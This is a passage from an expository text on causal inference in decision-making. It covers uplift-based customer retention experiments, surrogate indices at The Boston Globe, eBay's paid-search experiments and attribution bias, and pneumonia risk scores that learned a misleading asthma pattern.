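To check whether customers simply dislike being contacted, the researchers looked at another of the company's campaigns, which texted customers on a different type of plan and offered a cheaper handset in return for an 18-month commitment. Of those who declined, 0.54% left within three months, compared with 0.41% of a control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Contact alone is therefore a less likely explanation, although a text message is easier to ignore than a phone call.

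The researchers also compared customers who were in the top or bottom fifth for both overspending and variability of usage. Each of the four groups had about 2,565 people.

| Usage before the campaign | Left, control group | Left, campaign group |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, small overspend | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Steady, large overspend | 7.5% | 9.3% |
| Erratic, small overspend | 7.3% | 15.0% |
| Erratic, large overspend | 6.8% | 14.3% |

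Chance could explain the results in the two steady groups. In the erratic groups the increase is about four times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Without the campaign, customers in the four groups would have left at fairly similar rates, but the groups reacted to it very differently. With a conventional churn model, the company might well have targeted the wrong people, because earlier research had identified erratic and falling usage as predictors of leaving.

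Without a control group, the company might never have noticed the damage. Even with one, the comparison is valid only if it includes everyone the company assigned to either group. Leaving out the customers who refused the offer, on the grounds that they had not taken part, would have made the campaign look successful, because only 5.9% of those who accepted left, compared with 6.4% of the control group. But customers chose whether to accept, and those already inclined to leave had less reason to accept.

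### Targeting by uplift

If customers react so differently, a firm could run a small experiment first and use the results to decide whom to contact. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, tested this idea with data from two randomised field experiments, both described in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award*. In one, a membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal letters. In the other, a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up.

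The method has three steps:

1. Make the offer to a random part of a pilot sample and record who leaves.
2. Train a model on the pilot to estimate, from each customer's history, how much the offer changes their chance of leaving. Ascarza used random forests, which combine many decision trees.
3. Make the offer to those remaining customers for whom the model estimates the largest reduction.

Targeting by uplift led to churn rates 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points lower than targeting by risk. In some cases, contacting the customers at highest risk made them more likely to leave. Ascarza concludes that retention programmes sometimes fail because firms target the wrong customers, even when the incentive is good.

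Grewal (2019) explains in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility" Wins 2018 Award* that the comparison between the two kinds of campaign comes from simulations on the experimental data. Neither organisation ran them side by side. The simulations still give a fair estimate of what a given targeting rule would have achieved, because the offer was assigned at random. The customers the rule would select therefore include some who received the offer and some who did not, and the two groups can be compared. The estimate applies only to the customers and the offer in the experiment, and a later campaign could turn out differently.

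Uplift may also change over time. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) use repeated randomised campaigns to study whether some customers are consistently more responsive than others, and whether frequent contact makes people less responsive. If responsiveness depends mostly on timing or the particular promotion, a pilot will be a poor guide to the next campaign.

Ranking customers by their risk of leaving can also reduce profit, because a discount may keep a customer who spends very little or go to one who would have paid full price. Lemmens and Gupta (2020), in *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, therefore rank customers by the offer's effect on churn and later cash flows, minus its cost. They also train the model to avoid the most expensive mistakes and use it to decide how many customers to contact. In two field experiments, this approach produced significantly more profitable campaigns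 than competing methods.

### A campaign that kept customers

Targeting customers by their risk of leaving can work. Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Belo (2018), in *Target the ego or target the group*, ran a randomised experiment with a large company that sells television, internet and telephone service as a package. They used the records of more than a million households to build a model that predicted which would leave. Its best predictors included how long a household had been a customer, whether it was still under contract, and how much more it paid than the cheapest competitor charged. Every month for eight months, they took a random set of the households likely to leave and put some of them on a list for the company's call centre, which offered them deals to stay.

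Of the likely leavers who were not on the list, 17.2% left. Being on the list reduced this by 1.9 percentage points. The researchers also used call records to identify households in regular contact, and randomly chose whether the company would call a customer's friends as well. Calling the friends reduced the customer's chance of leaving by another 1.3 points, although the friends themselves were no less likely to leave. The estimated long-term value of the likely leavers rose by 2.1% when the company called only them, and by 6.4% when it also called their friends.

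This is strong evidence because the company chose customers with a churn model and the experiment directly measured the effect on departures. Godinho de Matos and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Burez and Van den Poel, in which a pay-television company contacted the 30% of customers at highest risk of leaving. Departures fell whether the company sent them free cinema tickets, an invitation to an event or just a satisfaction survey. The survey was the most profitable because it cost so little.

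Godinho de Matos and colleagues suggest that the results differ from those in South America partly because the television customers were under contract and would have paid a penalty for leaving early. The mobile customers could leave by letting their credit run out. This can't be the whole explanation, because a campaign for prepaid mobile customers has also succeeded. Ascarza, Ebbes and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment in which a phone company gave free credit to customers whose accounts were about to lapse. Both these customers and the people they were in touch with used their phones more and were less likely to leave. What the company said may matter as much as the contract, because customers who are advised to change plans learn that they have been paying too much, whereas those given free credit simply receive a gift.

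The television experiment shows that calling likely leavers was better than not calling them. It doesn't show that risk was the best way to choose them, because everyone on the call list was a likely leaver and the experiment did not compare this list with one based on uplift. If the call centre counted everyone who stayed as a success, it could report that it had retained 85% of the customers most likely to leave. But about 83% would have stayed without a call, so the calls saved a net total of about two households in every 100.

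### Short-term stand-ins for long-term revenue

A firm that runs experiments still has to decide what to measure. It may care about revenue over three years but need to plan its next campaign in six months. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) faced this problem at The Boston Globe, where the newspaper wanted to know which digital subscribers should get a discount.

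Their solution is called a *surrogate index*. It combines several early measurements, known as surrogates, into a forecast of the long-term outcome:

Ỹ = E_H[Y | S, X]

Here Y is long-term revenue, X describes the subscriber, and S contains the surrogates, which are the subscriber's payments and the number of articles read in each of 20 sections of the website over six months. The subscript H means that the forecast is based on historical records, in which long-term revenue is already known. The researchers used this forecast to fill in each subscriber's missing long-term revenue in a new experiment, then looked for subscribers whose forecast revenue rose because of the discount.

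This is a proxy objective, and it could fail just as the marketing agent's forecast did when product views stopped distinguishing enthusiasts from other customers. Yang and colleagues prove that it leads to the best policy under two conditions, provided that the experiment assigned discounts properly:

- **Surrogacy.** Once the surrogates and the subscriber's characteristics are known, the discount tells us nothing more about long-term revenue. This holds if the discount affects revenue only through the payments and reading that the newspaper measures.
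- **Comparability.** The surrogates must predict revenue in the experiment as they did in the historical records. Suppose that only devoted subscribers used to read a certain section, and that the discount attracts casual readers to it. Reading that section would then no longer be such a good sign.

The researchers admit that these conditions are unlikely to hold exactly, but they show that a weaker condition is enough for choosing who should get the discount. The index must correctly indicate whether the discount raises or lowers long-term revenue for every type of subscriber, but its estimate of the size of the change can be wrong.

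In August 2018, Yang and colleagues ran the first experiment, with about 45,000 subscribers. Of these, 806 received a discount that lowered the price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. Subscribers with a higher predicted risk of leaving were more likely to get the discount, but no one was certain to get it or certain not to, so the researchers could correct for the unequal odds.

They waited 18 months and then compared three ways of learning a policy, judging each by the revenue that the newspaper had actually received:

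- A policy learned from the six-month surrogate index earned $8 less per subscriber than one learned from the true 18-month revenue. The 95% confidence interval ran from $24 less to $5 more, so the two were statistically indistinguishable. They made the same choice for 72% of subscribers.
- The policy learned from the index was significantly better than giving nobody a discount.
- Policies learned from short-term revenue alone, over periods of one to six months, were not detectably better than giving nobody a discount.

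The third result shows that an obvious proxy can be a bad one. The newspaper immediately loses about $15.50 on each subscriber who gets the discount but would have paid full price, while the benefit of keeping a subscriber builds up over years. An index built from only one month of data also did no better than giving no discounts, probably because the discount period had not yet ended, so nobody had reacted to the return of the normal price.

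The confidence interval includes a meaningful loss, and the test covered only price discounts at one newspaper. Still, few proxies have passed a test in which researchers used the proxy to choose a policy and then checked that policy against the real outcome.

The policy for maximising the Globe's three-year revenue would have given the discount to 21% of subscribers. Predicted risk of leaving was one of the three most important variables in this choice. The policy often chose the subscribers at highest risk, but it chose some of those at very low risk even more often.

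In July 2019, the newspaper used this policy, with some added randomness, to choose subscribers for a second experiment with six different offers. The best policy based on the new data gave about a quarter of subscribers nothing, a quarter a thank-you email, and nearly all the rest a discount of less than a dollar a week. Yang and colleagues estimate that the policies from the two experiments would raise revenue by $4 million to $5 million over three years, though they calculated this from the index, not from three years of actual receipts. They also found some evidence that subscribers' responses had changed between the experiments, so they left the earlier data out of the new policy.

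### When a prediction is enough

The Globe's index only had to be right about the direction of each effect. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) make this point in general terms in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*. If τ(x) is the effect of an action on people with characteristics x, it is best to act when τ(x) is above some threshold. An estimate can be far from the truth and still be on the correct side of that threshold. If the budget covers only a fixed number of people, it is enough to rank people correctly by effect.

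Biased data can sometimes lead to better decisions than unbiased data. Suppose that a retention offer is worth its cost if it lowers a customer's chance of leaving by more than 5 points, and that the true reduction for one customer, Chloe, is 25 points. A small experiment gives estimates that are right on average but have a standard deviation of 20 points, so about one time in six the firm would wrongly decide not to call her. A model trained on a large set of confounded records gives estimates that average 40 points, with a standard deviation of 5. These estimates exaggerate the effect, but the firm would practically always call her. If confounding had instead lowered the average estimate to zero, the firm would make the wrong decision 84% of the time, and it can't tell from the records alone whether the bias is upward or downward.

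Fernández-Loría and Provost also defend the common practice of targeting people with a model that predicts only outcomes. They used data from Criteo, an advertising company that had shown an advertisement to a random 85% of nearly 14 million users. One model was trained to estimate the advertisement's effect on each user's chance of buying. Another was trained only on users who had not seen the advertisement, to predict who would buy without it. The second model had less than a sixth as much data and no information about how anyone responds to advertising, but it was at least as good at finding the people the advertisement affected most. In this dataset, the features that predicted buying also predicted responsiveness to the advertisement, and buying was much easier to predict.

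They give three conditions under which predicting outcomes can be a reasonable alternative to estimating effects:

1. Outcomes and effects are correlated.
2. Outcomes are easier to estimate than effects.
3. The firm uses the predictions only to rank people.

Churn models usually meet the second and third conditions, because the records contain plenty of departures and firms contact the customers at the top of the list. Whether a churn model is good enough therefore depends mainly on whether the customers at highest risk also respond best. Fernández-Loría and Provost cite an A/B test at a phone company in which a churn model raised by more than 50% the share of likely leavers who topped up. But they also name customer retention as an area where predicting outcomes has performed poorly, because some offers drive customers away.

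*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) starts from what the decision-maker already knows. A rain forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because people know what an umbrella does and that it won't affect the rain. A retention campaign is different because its purpose is to change who leaves. A prediction can also be enough if there is a *sufficient action*, one that improves the outcome for everybody regardless of their circumstances. The paper's example is a Los Angeles programme that predicts who is about to become homeless and offers them a large cash payment. If the money is effective enough for everyone, differences in its effect matter little and the main problem is to find the right people.

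They contrast this with an American programme that scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to claim benefits, and required those with high scores to attend training and other services. The model predicted the length of claims better than other states' models did, but researchers estimated that how much the services helped was generally unrelated to that prediction. Fairness may still justify putting the worst-off first in a public service, but a phone company has no comparable duty to the customers most likely to leave.

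The experiments differ in how far they met these conditions.

| Campaign | Did the action help nearly everyone? | Did predicted outcomes rank people as uplift did? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan advice (Ascarza and colleagues) | No, it increased departures overall | No churn score, but groups with similar risk reacted very differently |
| Gift and phone credit (Ascarza) | No, it sometimes drove away high-risk customers | No, ranking by uplift cut churn by 4.1 to 8.7 points more |
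| Calls to television customers (Godinho de Matos and colleagues) | It helped on average | Unknown |
| Newspaper discount (Yang and colleagues) | No, the best policy gave it to 21% | Only in part, since some low-risk subscribers were good targets |
| Online advertisement (Fernández-Loría and Provost) | Unknown | Yes, at least as well as the model of effects |

A firm that already targets customers by risk can find out where it belongs in this table without building a new model. It can withhold the offer from a random sample of each risk group and measure how much the offer reduces departures in each group. If the reduction is largest among the highest-risk customers, the churn model is identifying the customers on whom the offer has the most effect. Fernández-Loría and Provost recommend randomised experiments to evaluate targeting policies, including those based on predictions alone, and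 point out that evaluating a policy usually takes much less data than training a model of individual effects.

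## eBay's search advertising

In 2012, eBay tested whether its search advertising brought in sales that it would otherwise have missed. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2014), three economists who worked at the company's research lab, describe the test in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*. A search engine shows free links ranked by relevance alongside paid links that advertisers bid for. The advertiser pays only when someone clicks. eBay bid on more than 100 million keywords and keyword combinations, such as "used gibson les paul", using algorithms that it updated daily and that fed directly into the systems of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. eBay credited the ads with everything a user bought within 24 hours of clicking one.

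By this measure the ads did very well, but people who are about to buy something are also the most likely to click. Someone who wants a guitar searches for guitars, and someone already going to eBay may type "ebay" and click the top link because it is the quickest route. The intention to buy is a confounder because it leads to both the click and the purchase, and eBay had no record of it. A newspaper ad costs the same however readers respond, but the bill for search ads rises when more people want to buy, because more of them click.

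### Switching off the ads

In March 2012, eBay stopped advertising on searches that contained its own name, such as "ebay shoes", on the Microsoft and Yahoo search engines. Clicks from Microsoft's search engine to eBay fell by 5.6%. Blake and colleagues used traffic from Google, where the ads continued, to estimate the seasonal decline, and found that stopping the ads had reduced clicks by only 0.5%. Nearly everyone who would have clicked the ad used a free link instead.

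That estimate has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, and eBay did not choose the search engines at random. In a later experiment, it switched off the same kind of ad in a randomly chosen half of Germany's 16 states and again found no measurable effect on sales.

Other searches are a harder case, because someone who types "cell phone" may not know that eBay sells them. For 60 days, eBay stopped all its ads on these searches in 68 of the 210 US media markets, which had about 30% of its US traffic. According to the *Supplement to "Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness"* (2015), the researchers drew 133 markets at random, split them into two groups with similar sales histories, and tossed a coin to decide which group would lose its ads.

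In the regions without ads, the sales that eBay credited to advertising fell by more than 72%, but total sales hardly changed. Blake and colleagues estimate that the ads had been raising sales by 0.66%, with a standard error of 0.55 points, so the effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Google's researchers had reported that 89% of paid clicks would not have happened without the ads. eBay's data partly supported this, since the drop in total clicks was more than half as large as the drop in paid clicks. But people often move between Google and eBay several times while shopping, so eBay could lose many clicks without losing the sale. Even a count of the extra clicks caused by ads would therefore have been a poor proxy for extra sales.

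### Three estimates of the return

To calculate the return on the money spent, Blake and colleagues used this formula:

return ≈ β / (1 + β) × R / S − 1

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* estimates that the ads increased eBay's sales by 0.66%. eBay's own revenue and spending figures were confidential, so the paper uses public estimates of $2,881 million for annual US revenue and $51 million for annual spending on the ads. On these figures, the ads brought in about $19 million, a return of −63%.

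They compared this with two regressions of a kind common in the industry, using data from before the experiment. The last column below is calculated from the formula.

| Method | Estimated return | 95% interval | Implied share of revenue due to ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regression of revenue on spending | 4,173% | 4,139% to 4,205% | 76% |
| Regression with controls for region and date | 1,632% | 697% to 2,265% | 31% |
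| Experiment | −63% | −124% to −3% | 0.7% |

The simple regression is wrong partly because large regions have both more ad spending and more sales. Adding controls removes lasting differences between regions and nationwide changes from day to day, and the estimate falls by more than half, to "over 1,400%" according to the paper's introduction. But the controls do not remove temporary changes within a region. If more people in Chicago want to buy things one week, for example, both clicks and sales rise there.

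The experiment rules out that the ads broke even, but not that they had no effect. To recover $51 million, the ads had to raise sales by 1.8%, and the interval for β ends just below that. The margin is small and depends on public estimates of revenue and spending. However, the supplement also reports an estimate that doesn't use these totals. In that estimate, each extra dollar of advertising brought in about 20 cents, a return of −80%, and the interval again excludes breaking even.

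### Who responded to the ads

The ads did increase sales to some people. The effect was largest among those who had never bought anything on eBay, significant among those who had bought only one or two items in the previous year, and close to zero among those who bought more often. Ads also worked on customers who hadn't bought anything for more than a year. Blake and colleagues conclude that search ads work by telling people something they don't know, and regular customers already know what eBay sells.

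The average return was still negative because regular customers made most of the clicks, and eBay paid for every click. Even people who bought more than 50 items a year made 4% of their purchases after clicking an ad. A system that targets likely buyers will pick these customers first, although the ads have the least effect on their purchases.

The calculation covers only short-term sales. If enough of the new customers stayed for years, the ads might have paid for themselves, but Blake and colleagues did not estimate this.

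### Why more data can make a wrong answer look certain

The confidence interval is 66 percentage points wide for the simple regression and 121 points wide for the experiment, so anyone who judged the estimates by their precision would have trusted the regression more.

A 95% interval allows only for *sampling error*, the chance variation between one sample and another. *Bias* is an error that would remain if the analyst repeated the study many times and averaged the results. Suppose that an analyst compares the spending Y of people who clicked an ad (X = 1) with that of people who did not (X = 0). Let Y(1) be what a person would spend after clicking and Y(0) what the same person would spend otherwise. On average, the comparison gives:

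E[Y | X = 1] − E[Y | X = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = 1] + (E[Y(0) | X = 1] − E[Y(0) | X = 0])

The first term on the right is the effect of the ad on those who clicked. The term in brackets is the bias, which is how much more these people would have spent anyway. If each group has n people and spending has a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval is approximately:

observed difference ± 1.96 × s × √(2/n)

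More data shrinks the margin of error but not the bias, so the interval narrows around the effect plus the bias.

For example, suppose that the ad makes everyone spend $1 more, that people who click would have spent $10 more than others anyway, and that s is $50. If each estimate happens to equal its long-run average, the intervals are:

| People in each group | Clickers compared with non-clickers | Randomised experiment |
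|---|---|---|
| 100 | −$2.86 to $24.86 | −$12.86 to $14.86 |
| 10,000 | $9.61 to $12.39 | −$0.39 to $2.39 |
| 1,000,000 | $10.86 to $11.14 | $0.86 to $1.14 |

With 100 people in each group, the biased interval is wide enough to include the true effect of $1, but with a million in each group, it is only 28 cents wide and misses the true effect by almost $10.

### Whether detailed records can replace an experiment

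Recording more information about each person might reduce the bias, though adding more people doesn't. Facebook was a good place to test this because it has detailed data on its users and runs randomised experiments for advertisers. Researchers can ignore an experiment's control group, estimate the effect of the ads from the remaining records, and compare that estimate with the experimental result.

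*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) compared observational estimates of advertising's effects with results from randomized experiments for 15 Facebook campaigns, using 500 million observations. People who see an ad on Facebook differ from those who don't because they use the site more, the system shows ads to people it predicts will buy, and competing bids affect who sees the ad. In half of the campaigns, the observational estimates of the increase in purchases were wrong by a factor of three. Most were too high, but some were much too low, so advertisers can't correct the estimates by scaling them all down.

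*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), a later, larger study, tried two methods on 663 experiments with more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. Matching compares people who were about equally likely to see the ad. Double machine learning uses one model to predict who sees the ad and another to predict who buys, then looks for a relationship between the two models' errors. The table shows the median *lift*, the percentage increase in an outcome that each method attributes to the ads.

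| Type of outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to the cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning did better, but its median estimate for late outcomes was still almost five times the experimental median. In the 2023 version of *Close Enough?*, the median gap between observational and experimental estimates for these outcomes was 62 percentage points.

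Gordon and colleagues think the problem lies more in the data than in the models. Facebook holds an auction each time it can show someone an ad, and an analyst would need to know what data the system had about that person at that moment. Platforms rarely keep these records because there are billions of auctions a day. Advertisers have even less information than Facebook, so they are unlikely to do better.

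### How other advertisers reacted

eBay stopped advertising on its own name, which saved it more than $50 million a year according to Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*. The Harvard Business Review, the BBC and The Economist all covered the results in 2013. Rao and Simonov used several years of data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to find out whether other companies followed.

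They concentrated on 395 companies that, like eBay, rarely faced rival ads on searches for their names, and compared them with 145 that usually did. About 11% of the first group stopped advertising on their own names because of the news. The rest mostly carried on as before.

Some companies had good reasons to keep advertising. Simonov, Nosko and Rao had earlier found that a competitor in the top slot takes about 18% of the clicks. No competitors took eBay's place when it stopped advertising, but rivals in the Bing data were on average 8.4 percentage points more likely to advertise when a company's own ad was absent. Companies whose ads seemed to keep rivals away were less likely to react to the eBay study.

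A company that doubted whether eBay's result applied to it could have paused its own ads and watched its traffic. Rao and Simonov looked for sudden large changes in advertising, which such tests would produce, and found that they were no more common after the news. But about 72% of the 395 companies had made at least one such change during the five years, whether on purpose or because a budget ran out. Rao and Simonov used these changes to estimate how much traffic each company's ads brought in. The estimates did not predict which companies kept advertising.

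Possibly nobody at these companies analysed the data. Rao and Simonov also suggest a conflict of interest, since the marketing managers who would run a test might expose their own past mistakes or lose part of their budget. Blake and colleagues describe a similar conflict in the wider industry, where advertising platforms and many consultants earn more when clients spend more. In 2013 Google still advised advertisers on its help pages to calculate their return from sales made through its ads, without considering how many of those sales would have happened anyway.

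### Automated bidding in 2025 and 2026

Advertisers now leave more of these decisions to software. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI marketing*, reports that Google's Smart Bidding uses more than 20 signals in each auction, such as the user's location and device, and sets a bid based on a predicted outcome. From October 2026, Microsoft no longer lets advertisers set a maximum price per click on new campaigns that use automated strategies. In August, OpenAI made automated bidding the default for new groups of ads in ChatGPT.

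These systems need a record of which ads led to sales. Last-click attribution, which *Beyond Last-Click* (2025) calls the industry default, gives all the credit for a sale to the platform the customer interacted with most recently. Because this credit influences future budgets, platforms have an incentive to misreport the timing of clicks so that their own appear last.

Even with honest reports, a bidding system can learn to pay for sales that would have happened anyway. Wen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The (Marginal) Value of a Search Ad*, point out that existing bidding algorithms often value an ad at the revenue the advertiser gets when people see or click it. They give the example of a loyal customer who searches for cat food, ignores the ads and goes straight to a familiar brand. The correct value of winning the auction is:

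Δv = v₁ − v₀

where v₁ is what the advertiser earns if it wins and v₀ is what it earns if it loses. Suppose that v₁ is $2.00 and v₀ is $1.90. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the next-highest bid, the best bid is the value of winning, or 10 cents. A system that bids $2.00 might win at a price of $1.50 and leave the advertiser $1.40 worse off than if it had lost.

An advertiser never observes both v₁ and v₀ for the same search, so Wen and colleagues designed an algorithm that estimates the difference between them while it bids. They prove that its average loss per auction, compared with a bidder who knows the true values, shrinks towards zero over time. They assume that the competing bids come from a stable distribution and that the value of winning depends linearly on the recorded features of each search.

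Platforms vary widely in how much credited results overstate the effect of ads. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Attributed, But Not Incremental*, ran 18 rounds of experiments in up to eight markets on the ads TikTok buys to attract new users. In the eight comparisons reported in detail, the number of new users credited to ads was 179% to 334% higher than the number the ads actually brought in. Only about 23 to 36 of every 100 credited users came because of the ads.

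Credited sales were much more accurate on Meta's platforms. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023) analysed 2,226 experimental results and found that last-click credit per dollar exaggerated the true effect by a third on average. Ranking campaigns by last-click credit gave nearly the same order as ranking them by true effect, with a correlation of 0.89. Last-click credit might therefore serve a company quite well if it only wants to know which campaigns work best, just as a churn model can be good enough if it ranks people correctly. Gordon and colleagues warn that this may not hold for search ads, because people who search often already intend to buy, while people on social media are usually browsing.

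The choice of proxy also matters. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) ran experiments on the live campaigns of more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. They randomly withheld ads from some users to measure how many customers the ads gained. When the system targeted people likely to buy, the median cost of each extra customer was $38.16. They estimate that it would be $49.93 if the system targeted people likely to click. Predicted purchases only correlate with the ads' effect, but they were a better proxy for it than predicted clicks.

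Some companies now use experiments to correct the figures that guide their budgets. TikTok trained a model on past experiments to estimate how many new users its ads really bring in each day. In eight comparisons with later experiments, the model's errors ranged from −7% to +10%. After TikTok adjusted its budgets, the share of users credited to ads who would have come anyway fell by about 15 percentage points, but without a control group, TikTok could not show that the new figures caused the drop.

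Gordon and colleagues trained a model on experiments to predict the effect of a Meta campaign from its last-click sales and other features. The model explained 88% of the variation in incremental sales per dollar, whereas last-click credit taken at face value explained 19%. That share fell to 72% for advertisers not in the training data, and it also fell when the model predicted results from a different year. A company that relies on such a model therefore has to keep running experiments. Amazon already uses a version of the model.

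### Lesser-known companies

Blake and colleagues expected their findings to apply to other famous brands but not necessarily to small or new companies. People who have never heard of a company can't go to its website directly, and a new site rarely appears near the top of the free results. eBay's ads did work on new customers, and most people who see a small or new company's ads are like those customers.

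*A Large-Scale Field Experiment to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising*, by Coviello, Gneezy and Götte, describes a similar experiment with the car-shopping site Edmunds.com. When the site stopped advertising on searches for its own name, it lost more than half of the traffic that the ads had brought in, whereas eBay had lost almost none. The lost visits may not have reduced sales, since eBay's experiment with other keywords showed that a company can lose many clicks and still sell about as much. Still, a less famous company can't assume that free links will replace its ads.

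## Hospital risk scores

Doctors often have to decide how much care a patient needs before they know how the illness will develop. A risk score uses what doctors know when the patient arrives to estimate the chance of a bad outcome, such as death within 30 days. A hospital might use it to send low-risk patients home or to give high-risk patients extra help. But a score learned from past patients reflects the care those patients received, and using the score may change the care new patients receive.

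### Choosing pneumonia patients to treat at home

In the 1990s, a research team centred on the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. Hospitals differed widely in how often they admitted people with pneumonia. In *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia*, Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) attributed this partly to doctors' uncertainty about how ill their patients were. Treating mild cases at home would save money and be more comfortable for most of these patients. It could also be safer, because people with weak immune systems can catch other infections in hospital.

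*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model that predicted whether a patient would survive. The models used up to 46 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and other illnesses. The researchers had records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, of whom 10.86% died. They trained the models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the 30% of test patients that a model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

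All these patients had been in hospital, but the plan was to keep people like them at home. Cooper and colleagues therefore had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home.

In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) warned of the same problem with a program that learned if-then rules from these records. The clinicians on the project wanted a death rate of at most about 1% among patients the program rated low-risk. One set of rules met this standard, rating 1,521 test patients low-risk, of whom 15 died. But the other 1,506 had received hospital care, so their survival doesn't show that they could have done without it.

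### The asthma rule

In one dataset, a program learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than that of other pneumonia patients.

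Let A = 1 mean that a patient has asthma and Y = 1 that the patient dies. The model estimated

P(Y = 1 | A = 1) under the usual care,

but a doctor deciding whether to send the patient home needs

P(Y = 1 | A = 1, do(treat at home)).

Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when they go to intensive care, 25% would die at home, and 11% of other patients die. The model would rank people with asthma among the safest, and a hospital that followed the ranking would send them home first, although they would be in the greatest danger there. More hospital records would not help, because they would include nobody with asthma who stayed at home.

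The project's most accurate model was a neural network. Researchers often measure accuracy by the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than for a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient.

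These two figures come from a different group of patients. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) used 2,287 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax in Canada, some of whom had stayed at home. They tested the models on 686 of these patients. The models predicted "dire outcomes", which included deaths, severe complications and some emergency admissions to intensive care. Among the 14,199 hospital patients, the neural network outperformed logistic regression by only about 0.02.

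The team would also lose less accuracy than the gap of 0.09 suggests by choosing a model that people can read. Logistic regression had scored 0.83 when trained on half the data and did worse when trained on all of it, possibly because of how it selected variables. The if-then rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly different from the neural network's 0.863.

The team decided that the neural network was too risky to use on patients, because it had almost certainly picked up the same asthma pattern as the rules. The researchers could have dealt with asthma, for example by removing it from the data or retraining the network without asthma patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns they could not see. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive intensive treatment and therefore look safe to send home. Logistic regression had the same flaw, but anyone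 could find the weight for asthma and change it.

No hospital used the neural network to decide whom to admit, so the harm was predicted but not observed. Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many asthma patients went to intensive care or how many would have died at home. Their explanation is very plausible because it rests on medical knowledge, but they did not test it.

The same gap in the records affects estimates of how much good the network could have done. In the 2005 study, doctors had treated 280 of the 686 test patients at home, and five of these had a dire outcome. At one threshold, the network would have sent home 394 patients, of whom five also had a dire outcome. Cooper and colleagues calculated that admitting fewer patients could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital. The researchers acknowledge that they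 don't know how these patients would have fared at home. They assume the outcomes would have been the same, and so count any patient who avoided a dire outcome because of hospital care as someone who didn't need it.

### Why an insurer could use the same model

In his talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says the original pneumonia model is correct for an insurer but needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose treatment. An insurer may want only to forecast how many of its customers with pneumonia will die. Next year's asthma patients will go to intensive care just as last year's did, so in the invented example above, 5% is the right forecast, and changing it to 25% would make it less accurate.

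A doctor who sends an asthma patient home because the model forecasts low risk removes the care that made the forecast true. The insurer would have the same problem if it stopped paying for asthma patients' intensive care because they seemed to be at low risk. Whether the forecast can guide a decision therefore depends on whether that decision changes the care patients receive. Testing the model on more patients who received the usual care can't show whether it does.

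### Editing a readable model

Caruana and colleagues propose using models that experts can read and correct. Theirs is a *generalised additive model* with some pairwise terms:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here each x is a fact about the patient. Each fⱼ is a graph of how many points that fact adds to or subtracts from the risk score, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts, such as age and cancer. The odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, and one extra point multiplies them by about 2.7. An expert can read the graphs one at a time and delete or redraw any of them.

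The model for the 14,199 patients had 56 terms. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, so being readable did not reduce its accuracy in this comparison. It learned the asthma pattern, as the models of the 1990s had. Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the asthma term to zero or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk.

This remedy works only if somebody notices the mistake. The new model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care. The team in the 1990s missed both patterns, even though it used readable models and already knew about the problem with asthma. In his talk, Caruana adds heart disease and an obstructed airway to these examples.

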